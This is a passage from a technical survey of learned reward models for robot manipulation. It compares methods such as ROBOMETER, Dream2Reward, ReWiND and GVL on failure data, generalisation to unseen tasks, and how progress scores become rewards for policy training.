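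To test whether it does, Liang and colleagues use *Kendall's tau*, which compares a model's ranking of attempts with the true one. Every possible pair of attempts counts as agreement if both rankings put the same one ahead, and as disagreement if they put different ones ahead. For $n$ attempts with $C$ agreements and $D$ disagreements,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose the model scores a failure 0.3, a partial success 0.2 and a success 0.9. It orders two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and random scores give about 0. This version counts a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement.

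The table compares three versions of ROBOMETER on real recordings from scenes outside the training data. The last column is the average difference between the final rewards of successful and failed attempts.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
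| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If no attempts tie, these tau values mean the model orders about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. Value-order correlation hardly changes.

More than two-thirds of the gain in tau came before the model had trained on any failed attempts. Failures mattered more in a smaller experiment in the LIBERO simulator, where comparisons raised tau from 0.63 to 0.74 and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. One likely reason is that those failures came from the same simulator as the test, though from different tasks. Liang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on two of the unseen simulated tasks, and the policies learned fastest with the version of the reward model that had trained on failures.

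Training on failures doesn't make up for a weak reward model, however. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both ROBOMETER and the VLM it was built from on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 recordings of robot successes, failures and corrections. The plain VLM reached a tau of only 0.07 to 0.10, depending on how much of the network they updated, while ROBOMETER's rose from 0.44 to about 0.80. They still expect ROBOMETER to miss rare failures and those a camera can't see, such as a weak grip on a cup that hasn't slipped yet.

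### The argument for collecting bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reliable reward models need far more recordings of real robots behaving badly. Their evidence is a test of three reward models on RoboArena attempts: ReWiND, trained on Open X-Embodiment; Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts a general-purpose VLM, here without further training, to estimate progress from a video's frames; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned on progress labels.

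For each instruction, a person had scored several policies' attempts from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues counted how often a reward model put two attempts in the same order as the person did. Guessing would give 50%. On pick-and-place tasks, the three models agreed with people 72% to 77% of the time. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s, in percent, for pouring and for turning objects to a new position. On tasks with tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was 52% to 62%.

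Tian and colleagues also recorded a robot that had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. The robot had reached the lid, lifted it and moved it towards the table, so the video looked much like a successful one.

Some of the decline on harder tasks may simply come from comparing attempts of similar quality. The test counts every pair with unequal human scores, so a pair rated 10 and 15 matters as much as a pair rated 0 and 100. If policies do poorly at wiping whiteboards, more of the pairs may have similar scores. The lid example supports the argument more directly, because the mistake is obvious to a person.

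Next, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. This required no retraining and showed which form of example was useful:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference.
- Descriptions with videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the mistakes are easy to see.
- Videos with a reward for every step improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

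Those step-by-step rewards came from GVL and were not written by hand. GVL scored a pair of attempts ten times, and Tian and colleagues kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had. They then used the worse attempt's scores as the example. The failures came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement shows the value of seeing failures on the task being tested. It is weaker evidence about whether a large collection of failures would help with a new task.

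Tian and colleagues argue that missing sensors can't fully explain why reward models miss bad behaviour. Cameras can't measure force or touch, but people noticed the mistakes from the same videos. They also argue that having the model report its uncertainty wouldn't replace collecting failures, because developers need bad attempts to measure how often the model wrongly approves one.

Robots already fail during debugging, evaluation and everyday use. Laboratories could keep and share recordings of these failures, so the proposal doesn't depend on staging them.

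### Learning from success alone

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses no failures, artificial negatives or progress labels. Its model learns to predict what should happen next in a successful attempt. During practice, it compares this prediction with what happens.

The system works with image features from a frozen encoder. Given the instruction and about a second of video, a generative model predicts the features half a second later, assuming the attempt is going well. Let $v$ be the predicted change in the features and $u$ the actual change. The reward depends on whether the two changes have the same direction and a similar size:

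$$r=m\cos(u,v)-0.3\,(1-m),\qquad m=\frac{\min(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert v\rVert)}{\max(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert v\rVert)}$$

The cosine is 1 if the changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The size term $m$ is 1 if they are equally large and falls towards 0 as their sizes diverge. The reward is 1 if the scene changes as predicted, 0.35 if it changes in the right direction but by half the expected amount, and −1 if it changes by the expected amount in the opposite direction. If the arm stalls when it should be moving, $m$ is near 0 and the reward is about −0.3, so hovering over the plate is no longer rewarded.

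Zhang and colleagues tested this reward on 400 recordings of four real tasks, including putting a cucumber on a plate and a package in a bag. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Dream2Reward reached 0.95, and ROBOMETER, which had been trained on failures, reached 0.93. Without the instruction, Dream2Reward's AUC fell to 0.80. With only the direction or only the size of the change, it was 0.92.

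The test has a weakness that affects both models. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a policy. A score that only separated a person's smooth movements from a policy's hesitant ones would also have done well.

Policy training avoids this problem. On the four real tasks, Zhang and colleagues used each reward model to label a fixed set of demonstrations and policy attempts, then trained a critic on the labels to guide the policy. The robot succeeded in 69 of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 56 with ROBOMETER, 45 with Robo-Dopamine and 34 without any reward. Dream2Reward's lead over ROBOMETER is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that learning only from successes put it at a disadvantage.

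Dream2Reward doesn't use failure data, but it still has to handle unfamiliar situations. Once the cup is lying under the table, the model has to predict how a successful attempt would continue from there, and its demonstrations may contain nothing similar. The prediction, and therefore the reward, could be wrong. The method should be best at detecting the moment when an attempt goes wrong, since the situation just before it is still familiar.

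### Which failures are worth collecting

In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) made the most direct comparison of failure data. They fine-tuned ROBOMETER separately on four sources of failure, each covering the same five tabletop tasks. For the first, a person guided the robot's arm by hand through a failed attempt, and the robot replayed it. The other three were attempts by the policy π0, videos of a person failing by hand, and simulated failures in a digital copy of the scene. The simulator could make the robot release an object too early, leave the gripper open or miss the target, and it scored each attempt by the number of milestones the robot had reached.

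Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then used the rewards to improve π0 on three of the tasks, with a person also signalling success. The robot succeeded in an average of 40% of trials with the original ROBOMETER and 60% to 73% with the fine-tuned versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average but took the most work, and the less laborious sources did nearly as well.

The largest problem with the original reward appeared in a cup-stacking task. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the model gave the scene a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any. Training on this reward lowered the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%.

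Unlike the original model, the fine-tuned models had also trained on successful attempts at these tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training on the same objects and camera view, rather than from the failures. Testing a version fine-tuned only on the successes would separate the two effects.

Adding failure data helped only up to a point. On a separate set of 250 recorded attempts, the reward model ranked them best after fine-tuning on about ten simulated failures per task, and did worse than the original ROBOMETER at 25 to 30. Ten π0 attempts per task were as useful as five hand-guided ones, but fine-tuning on twenty was worse than not fine-tuning. Larger datasets also meant longer training in this experiment, so overtraining may have caused the decline.

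Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that adding failures to GVL's prompt barely changed its results, in contrast to the gains that Tian and colleagues had reported earlier. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used GPT-4o as the VLM and supplied one score for each whole attempt. Tian and colleagues used GPT-5, and their largest gains came from supplying a score for every step.

Much of this dispute relies on rankings of recorded attempts, which may not predict how well a policy learns. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success on three simulated tasks. Across 15 combinations of reward and real-world task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between ranking quality and success, which could be due to chance. Rankings did identify the faulty cup-stacking reward, but they were a poor guide for choosing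 among the better ones.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Tian and colleagues make. Dream2Reward and the version of ROBOMETER trained without failed attempts show that a reward model can learn to recognise many failures without training on real ones. A small number of failures from the robot's own task may still be worth collecting, particularly when a bad attempt looks like a good one. No experiment has shown that a very large collection of failures from other robots could replace them.

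The current mixture of data falls short on wrong placements. For their survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 models on videos of real robots, with labels for the moments when a task lost progress. General-purpose VLMs detected dropped objects much more often than objects put in the wrong place. Specialised reward models responded to wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half of them. A drop resembles a rewound video, whereas a cup placed neatly on the wrong plate looks like progress in every frame. The model can recognise that mistake only by checking the plate against the instruction.

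Developers can look for such mistakes by running the starting policy a few times before they freeze the reward. This reveals only the mistakes the policy already makes, though, and it may make new ones as it trains.

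## Using one reward model on tasks it was not trained on

A frozen reward saves little work if every new task needs its own demonstrations. At five demonstrations per task, 500 tasks would take 2,500 recordings, which an engineer could also use to train a policy by behaviour cloning. The reward would still let the robot learn from its failures, but would not reduce the recording. If a reward model works on unfamiliar tasks, the same demonstrations serve all of them. ReWiND's simulated experiments used 100 local demonstrations, five for each of 20 tasks, and any further task that the model can score needs only a written instruction.

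### What "new" can mean

Suppose a reward model has trained on recordings of one arm putting an orange cup on a red plate. A later recording can differ from them in several ways:

- Wording: the instruction is now "set the mug on the dish".
- Scene: a dozen other objects stand on the table.
- Camera: the view is from the side instead of from above.
- Motion: a bottle stands in the way, so the arm has to reach around it.
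- Robot body: a five-fingered hand replaces the gripper.
- Task: the robot has to hang the cup on a hook.

Zhang and colleagues call a task unseen if it needs a new sequence of actions, looks different from the training images or comes with a new instruction. A small change can meet this definition. One of their real-robot tasks counted as unseen because its instruction referred to a "fruit-colored object", and another because of the clutter around a bin.

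Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with others. A reward model that takes only images and text may work well with a new gripper on a task such as putting a cup on a plate, because the cup still ends up on the plate. The same model may fail at closing a drawer if its training data only showed drawers being opened, because the images it learned to score as progress now show a drawer further from the goal.

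### A small model with local demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues tested ReWiND's reward model on 17 Meta-World tasks that were not in its training data. These tasks looked similar to the 20 training tasks but required new motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it. The training data also included the public recordings from Open X-Embodiment.

The comparison included four other reward models. LIV scores how well an image matches an instruction, using features learned from videos of people in kitchens. RoboCLIP scores how well a whole video matches the instruction. Video-Language Critic (VLC) learns to score later frames above earlier ones. GVL here uses Google's Gemini as its VLM. All numbers in the table are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

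| Reward model | Frame order in successful videos | Ranking of failures, near misses and successes | Frame order with reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIV | −0.04 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| LIV, fine-tuned on the local demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| RoboCLIP | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VLC | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| ReWiND without public recordings | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
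| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

VLC and the fine-tuned LIV were trained on the local demonstrations but not on ReWiND's public recordings, so the fairest comparison is with ReWiND trained without those recordings. That version did only slightly better than VLC on successful videos but was much better at ranking attempts, which matters more while a robot is still failing.

Removing the public recordings lowered the ranking correlation from 0.82 to 0.76 and the result for reworded instructions from 0.74 to 0.55. Removing the local demonstrations instead lowered the ranking correlation to 0.18 but slightly improved the result for reworded instructions, to 0.78. The public data seem to supply a wider range of language, while the local demonstrations let the model tell good attempts from bad ones in this particular workspace. An engineer who moved the robot to a very different kitchen would therefore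 probably have to record another set of demonstrations.

A language model can also supply varied wording. Zhang and colleagues used one to write five to ten extra instructions for each local task. Without these instructions, the correlation for reworded instructions fell to 0.52 and the ranking correlation to 0.62.

ReWiND did badly on a real recording of two arms picking up a sponge, passing it from one to the other and scrubbing a plate. The demonstration succeeded, but the reward did not follow its progress. The public data contained similar instructions, but these did not make up for the lack of two-armed robots in the data and the camera's poor view of the sponge.

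### A large model for many robots

ROBOMETER is meant to work without local demonstrations. Liang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL, a VLM with four billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. Their dataset combines Open X-Embodiment and other robot collections with simulated attempts, failures, videos of people in kitchens, and paired recordings of people and robots.

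The test used 976 recordings collected for it at three institutions. None of the recordings had been in the training data of any model compared. They show six bodies, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from ROBOMETER's training data. The other models included Robo-Dopamine, RoboReward and VLAC, which predicts both actions and rewards.

| Reward model | Data for reward training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau |
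|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with GPT-5 mini | None | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| VLAC, 8 billion parameters | 300,000 recordings | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 8 billion | 100,000 recordings | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | RoboReward's data | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| ROBOMETER | RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND's design, enlarged | ROBOMETER's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| ROBOMETER | ROBOMETER's data | 0.94 | 0.64 |

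When ROBOMETER and RoboReward used the same data, ROBOMETER's training method raised tau by 0.05. The larger dataset added another 0.09. Robo-Dopamine's result may understate its ability, because it normally receives an image of the goal and did not receive one in this test.

Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND's transformer to 500 million parameters and trained it on the same million recordings as ROBOMETER, yet its rankings were no better than chance. This agrees with the 0.18 that Zhang and colleagues measured without local demonstrations. Adding public data does not seem to let this design rank attempts in an unfamiliar workspace. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs a large pretrained backbone to generalise this widely.

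### Prompting a model with no reward training

A VLM that was never trained on rewards can also score a robot's video by estimating how complete the task is in each frame. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found that when they showed a VLM the frames in order, it tended to give steadily rising percentages whether or not the attempt was good.

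Their method, GVL, removes this shortcut by shuffling the frames. The prompt contains the instruction, the first frame marked as the start, and 30 frames in random order. The VLM writes a completion percentage for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers still in its context, and software then puts the frames back in order. The marked first frame shows which way the video runs, much as ReWiND's position code does.

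Giving the VLM all the frames together also helps. On one large robot dataset, GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average value-order correlation of 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the VLM scored each frame separately. GVL worked less well when the camera angle was poor or the arm blocked the view. Ma and colleagues also warn that value-order correlation suits tasks whose frames have a single natural order, unlike wiping and stirring.

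GVL requires the VLM to write numbers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that this is what smaller open models do badly, even when they understand the video. Their prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the instruction and asks whether the statement is true. The VLM doesn't have to write an answer, because the reward comes from the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word:

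$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid o_{1:t},z)$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ are the frames so far and $z$ is the instruction. A probability of 50% gives a reward of −0.69, and a probability of 1% gives −4.6. On 33 public robot datasets, this reward had a value-order correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL using the same eight-billion-parameter VLM.

The reward also depended on the instruction. Successful videos averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the right instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with one from another task. An earlier version, which used the probability of the whole instruction, worked less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that it rewarded videos just for showing an object named in the instruction. If the instruction is to peel an apple, any video containing an apple makes the word "apple" more likely.

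Researchers disagree about how well TOPReward works. On the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, its value-order correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.86 for ROBOMETER. On the ROBOMETER test set, Liang and colleagues measured only 0.40 for TOPReward, with a tau of 0.13. Prompt format may explain part of the gap, since Chen and colleagues found that using a chat template could make the results much worse. They also found that TOPReward separates successes from failures slightly better than ROBOMETER does, but for that test they combined several prompts into a different score, so the evidence that the plain reward can rank attempts is still weak.

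Specialised models no longer beat prompted ones at ranking finished attempts, as they clearly did in early 2026. In the November 2026 benchmark by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol reached a tau of 0.70 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.65 with a fixed prompt and no reward training. The best specialised model, Flora-Rewarder (not the FLORA method described earlier), reached 0.57, and ROBOMETER 0.47.

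The prompt still makes a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a tau of 0.27 with GVL's shuffled frames and 0.60 with the frames in order. Shuffling corrected a weakness of older models, but it may remove information that newer models can use. Both figures are for the final score of a whole attempt, which is easier to judge than the reward at every step.

### Steering a model with a few demonstrations

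Demonstrations can improve a reward model without changing its parameters. The simplest way is to put one in the prompt. On 250 difficult tasks for two-armed robots, GVL's median value-order correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.37 when Ma and colleagues added one demonstration of the same task, with its frames shuffled and labelled.

Demonstrations can also help to choose the wording of the instruction. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, use a VLM that answers only whether the task is complete. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs as few as three demonstrations, in which a person has marked when the task succeeds. Software cuts each one off after every frame, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second VLM looks at the clips that the first one judged wrongly and proposes a new instruction $p$. The software keeps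 the new wording if it increases

$$\text{score}(p)=\text{TNR}(p)+0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The search runs for 100 steps before the policy starts practising, and the wording then stays fixed.

TPR has a small weight because rewarding failure is dangerous. In a task of picking up a can and putting it in a bin, the VLM with the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. With the optimised instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips but rejected 31.2% of the finished ones. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007, but an instruction that made the VLM reject everything would score 1.000. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different starting points and with different VLMs, and keep the best result.

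Many of the new instructions add visible details, such as describing a nut as "a gray circular object". Others are wrong but effective, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that fits how the VLM interprets the image. An instruction like this could stop working when the lighting or camera changes, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting to a few demonstrations. The acceptance rates also come from the same clips that guided the search, and all the negative clips show good but unfinished attempts. But policies learned better with the optimised wording, which is some evidence that it also helps with real failures.

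Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Yuheng*, use a demonstration as a measuring scale. A person or program picks several keyframes from it and gives each one a progress value $p_i$. A fine-tuned VLM then compares the robot's current image with the keyframes and assigns each a probability $\pi_i$. The progress score is the weighted average:

$$\hat p=\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i$$

For the cup task, the keyframes might show the untouched cup (0), the cup in the gripper (0.25), the cup above the plate (0.70) and the cup on the plate (1). If the model gives the second keyframe a probability of 0.3 and the third 0.7, the score is 0.565. The user can also change a keyframe's value. When Liu and colleagues raised one from 20% to 60% in a drawer-closing task, the model's score for that moment rose from 20.3% to 59.9%.

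Yuheng was tested on 1,101 recordings of 90 unseen tasks, and about 60% of the recordings showed failed attempts. On an average of three agreement measures, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 75.7%, GPT-6 Astra 75.5% and ROBOMETER 63.5%. Yuheng, a specialised model, and GPT-6 Astra, a general one, received the same keyframes and effectively tied. ROBOMETER can't take keyframes as input, so it received only the instruction.

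Keyframes alone don't explain Yuheng's lead over ROBOMETER. ROBOMETER and the smaller version of Yuheng build on the same four-billion-parameter VLM. The smaller Yuheng scored 73.3% when trained on labels that describe what the robot had achieved, but 62.7%, slightly below ROBOMETER, when trained on $t/T$ labels from successful recordings. Yuheng's 16,321 training recordings also include failures, which $t/T$ can't label. The comparison may still favour Yuheng somewhat, because the same annotation procedure produced the training and test labels, although people checked the test labels.

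Yuheng scores each image separately, so it can confuse movements that pass through the same positions, such as opening and closing. It also needs one demonstration of every new task, but this takes much less work than a set of teleoperated recordings, especially if the demonstrator doesn't need a robot.

### Learning from videos of people

A person can film a task in seconds, and large collections of such videos already exist. But *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) explains that human motion can't directly supervise a robot's actions, because people and robots differ in body shape, possible actions and control. For example, a wrist movement that suits a five-fingered hand may be useless to a two-fingered gripper.

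A reward model can ignore most of these differences. The cup moves from the table to the plate whether a hand or a gripper carries it. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes X-Sim, a method based on the same idea, which reconstructs the scene from a human video in simulation and learns from the motion of the objects instead of the motion of the hand. *RoboPCA* (2026) lists reward learning as one of three established uses of human video, along with training visual features and extracting the path of the hand.

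Training on human videos alone has not been enough for a small model. LIV, which learned from kitchen videos, scored close to random on the unseen Meta-World tasks until Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on robot demonstrations. This was a hard test, because simulated images of a robot arm look very different from a real kitchen. ROBOMETER was trained on human and robot recordings together, but its main ablations vary the losses, the failure data and the network, so they don't show how much the human videos contributed.

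Larger models have made better use of videos of people. One video of a person doing the task improved GVL's scores for a two-armed robot. Liu and colleagues gave Yuheng four keyframes from a video of a human hand putting a cucumber in a crate, then used it to score three robot attempts. The final score was 97.6% for a successful attempt with a gripper and 90.1% for a successful attempt with a five-fingered robot hand. When the robot hand dropped the cucumber outside the crate, the score rose to 42.3% during the grasp and ended at 1.1%. Three attempts at one task show only that this is possible, and the cucumber's position is nearly enough to judge success in this task.

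Human video is likely to help less when success depends on how the robot holds or presses something, since a person can tighten their grip on a slipping cup without visibly moving. People and robots may also spend different shares of a task on each stage, so the same grasp can get different $t/T$ labels in human and robot videos.

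## Training a policy on the learned reward

A progress model scores each frame, and an engineer has to turn those scores into a reward. Giving the robot its score as the reward at every step can favour the wrong policy, even if every score is correct.

### From score to reward

Suppose an attempt at the cup task can last up to 100 steps and progress rises by 0.02 per step. One policy puts the cup on the plate at step 50, which ends the attempt. Another reaches 0.9 at step 45, with the cup just above the plate, and hovers there until time runs out. Without a discount, their returns are

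$$\text{finish: }\sum_{t=1}^{50}0.02\,t=25.5\qquad\qquad\text{hover: }\sum_{t=1}^{45}0.02\,t+55\times0.9=70.2$$

The hovering policy collects nearly three times as much, because the sum depends on how long the robot stays in a good situation.

Rewarding only the *change* in progress at each step removes this advantage. The changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so the policy that finishes receives a total of 1.0 and the one that hovers receives 0.9. The reward must subtract as much for a fall in progress as it adds for an equal rise. Otherwise, an arm could accumulate more reward by repeatedly lifting and dropping the cup. The two totals differ by only 0.1, so a model that scores the hovering pose 0.1 too high would give both policies the same total reward.

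### What potential-based shaping guarantees

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved when an engineer can safely add such payments to an existing reward. Their result covers the potential-based shaping that FLORA uses. If $r_t$ is the task's own reward and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that scores situations, the shaped reward is

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

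Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. This holds for any potential, so a bad progress model can slow learning but can't make a wrong policy optimal.

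The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies for the task's own reward, so it doesn't help when progress is the whole objective and $r_t$ is always zero. If the potential is set to zero at the end, the last step subtracts 0.9 from the hovering policy's return and 1.0 from the finishing policy's, leaving both with zero. The earlier difference between 1.0 and 0.9 exists only because the simple version omits this subtraction. Without it, the policy maximises the model's score for the final frame, including any error in that score.

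A shaped progress reward therefore needs a separate signal that the task is complete.

### Success bonuses and endings

ReWiND pays the progress score itself and relies on a large bonus to make finishing worthwhile:

$$r_t=R(o_{1:t},z)+b\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{success at }t]$$

An attempt ends when the robot succeeds. Zhang and colleagues set the bonus $b$ to 200 for simulated attempts of at most 128 steps, so hovering can't earn as much as finishing. On the real arms, the bonus is 125 and an attempt can last 250 steps. Without a discount, hovering near the plate for most of that time could earn more than finishing. With the discount of 0.99 from the simulated experiments, 250 steps of hovering earn at most 92, so finishing earns more.

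A policy can't learn from a bonus it has never received, so ReWiND also adds the bonus to the last frame of every demonstration during pre-training. Its value estimates then include the bonus before the robot starts practising.

In the online experiments with ROBOMETER, Liang and colleagues add the progress score to a base reward of −1 at every step before success and 0 at success. A robot that hovers at a progress score of 0.9 therefore receives −0.1 per step, and only a successful step can earn a positive reward. For a task with two stages, the base reward is −2 during the first stage. Even the worst step of the second stage is then no worse than the best step of the first, so the robot has no reason to stay in the first stage.

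The table applies these conversions to the two policies, without a discount.

| Reward | Finishes at step 50 | Hovers at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress at every step | 25.5 | 70.2 |
| Progress at every step, attempt continues after success | 75.5 | 70.2 |
| Change in progress | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Shaping with zero potential at the end, plus 1 for success | 1.0 | 0 |
| Progress plus a bonus of 125 (ReWiND) | 150.5 | 70.2 |
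| Progress minus 1 until success (ROBOMETER) | −23.5 | −29.8 |

Every row except the first ranks the policies correctly, but the last two rows depend on reliable success detection. With ROBOMETER's conversion, a false detection ends the attempt and stops the penalty for further steps, so the robot can gain by triggering one.

The simplest method rewards only final success, not progress. Gumbsch and colleagues use a VLM to judge once, at the end of each attempt, whether the robot succeeded, and give a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. This takes far less computation than scoring every frame, but the reward is sparse.

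### Selecting recordings and actions

Errors in a learned reward do more damage the harder a policy optimises against it. Liang and colleagues explain in their survey that a reward used to choose among finished attempts only has to rank them correctly, whereas a policy trained on a shaped reward keeps searching for higher scores and can exploit the reward's errors. The least demanding use of a learned reward is therefore to select training data for a policy to imitate.

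Current models are reasonably good at picking out successful attempts. On the survey's benchmark, the top tenth of attempts ranked by ROBOMETER, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol contained about twice the share of complete successes as a random selection. RoboReward did this even though it was the worst of the specialised models at detecting lost progress during an attempt.

Liang and colleagues used ROBOMETER to find useful material in unlabelled recordings. Each of the 50 recordings showed a two-armed robot doing the same five tasks in random order. Software cut the recordings into 615 segments wherever the arms' speed or the grippers' state changed. For each instruction, they kept the 100 segments whose progress scores rose most steadily. Alternatively, they kept the 100 that ranked highest when ROBOMETER compared segments in pairs.

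They then fine-tuned the pretrained policy π0.5 on the selected segments for two of the tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer. The resulting success rate averaged 4.5 times that of the best competing selection method. One competitor, SigLIP, measures how well images match text. Policies trained on its selections often reached for the drawer without opening it, probably because a failed attempt matches "open the red drawer" about as well as a successful one.

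A reward model can also select actions while the robot works. In a small test, Liang and colleagues paired ROBOMETER with DreamZero, a model that generates possible actions and short videos of their predicted results. ROBOMETER ranked the videos, and success on a cluttered table rose from 20% to 70%. Such gains don't always come from accurate ranking, because having several candidates to choose from can help by itself. An unsuitable scorer can also make a policy worse. In a test cited by the survey, which used deliberately difficult instructions, one cut a π0 policy's simulated success to under a fifth.

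### Weighted imitation

Selection keeps or discards a whole recording or segment. Weighted imitation adjusts how strongly the policy copies each short run of actions, called an *action chunk*:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(s_t,a_{t:t+N-1})\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the behaviour cloning loss. If every weight $w_t$ is 1, training is standard imitation learning. If the weight increases with how much progress rises during the chunk, the policy learns more from a clean fold than from ten seconds of fumbling with a sleeve.

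Chen and colleagues used SARM's stage-aware scores this way to train a policy to fold T-shirts. It succeeded 83% of the time when the shirt started flat and 67% when it started crumpled, compared with 8% and 0% for plain behaviour cloning. The method suits folding because even good demonstrations contain a lot of wasted motion.

SARM-style weighting did less well on precise assembly. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its own method, GR-BC, which calculates progress without a learned reward model. The four test tasks included pushing a memory stick into a slot about a millimetre wide.

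GR-BC joins all the recordings of a task into one graph. Consecutive moments are linked, and so are moments from different recordings that look alike in all three camera views and have the gripper in the same state. A search backwards from the successful endings gives the smallest number of steps left from every moment, which the software converts to a progress score from 0 to 1. The weight of a chunk is

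$$w_t=\begin{cases}1+\beta\tanh(\kappa\,\Delta_t) & \text{if }\Delta_t>\delta\text{ and }d_t\le\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the gain in progress over the chunk and $d_t$ is the deepest dip along the way. The constants $\beta$ and $\kappa$ set how much a larger gain counts, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are thresholds. A good grasp from an attempt that later failed can therefore keep a positive weight, while a slip within a successful attempt gets zero.

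After each round, the robot collected 80 to 120 new attempts on average, depending on the task, with a person taking over when necessary. The software then rebuilt the graph and retrained the policy. GR-BC reached 91% success after a few rounds and finished ahead of SARM-style weighting on all four tasks.

The progress scores help explain the difference. In recordings of successful attempts, Li and colleagues marked 100 moments when the robot or its operator had gone off course. The graph's score fell at 92% of them, ROBOMETER's at 69%, SARM's at 48% and ReWiND's at none. The graph had an advantage because it drew on failed attempts at the same tasks, with each outcome labeled.

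A graph can't score situations unlike any in the recordings. This matters little when the policy only copies recorded actions, because every situation to be scored is already in the data. A robot that practises also needs a reward for unfamiliar situations, and a learned model is more useful for this.

### Offline reinforcement learning

The weights above depend only on what happens during one chunk, but a careful grasp may show little immediate progress and still make the next twenty steps much easier. Offline reinforcement learning accounts for such delayed effects by estimating future reward from the recordings, without new attempts.

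When training on fixed data, a learning algorithm may choose an unrecorded action because it overestimates that action's value. If the robot could practice, it would try the action and correct the estimate, but without practice the error remains. *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), the algorithm used in both the ReWiND and ROBOMETER experiments, avoids this problem by evaluating only recorded actions.

IQL trains three networks. The first, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Its target is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation:

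$$\mathcal{L}_Q=\bigl(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma V(s')\bigr)^2$$

The second network, $V(s)$, estimates how well the robot could do from $s$ by choosing among the better recorded actions. Its loss is lopsided:

$$\mathcal{L}_V=\begin{cases}\tau\,u^2 & u\ge0\\(1-\tau)\,u^2 & u<0\end{cases}\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $\tau$ is a setting of the algorithm, not Kendall's tau. Suppose the recordings contain two equally common actions from the same situation, worth 0 and 10. With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ settles at the average, 5. With $\tau=0.7$, the value Liang and colleagues used, it settles at 7, and it approaches 10 as $\tau$ approaches 1.

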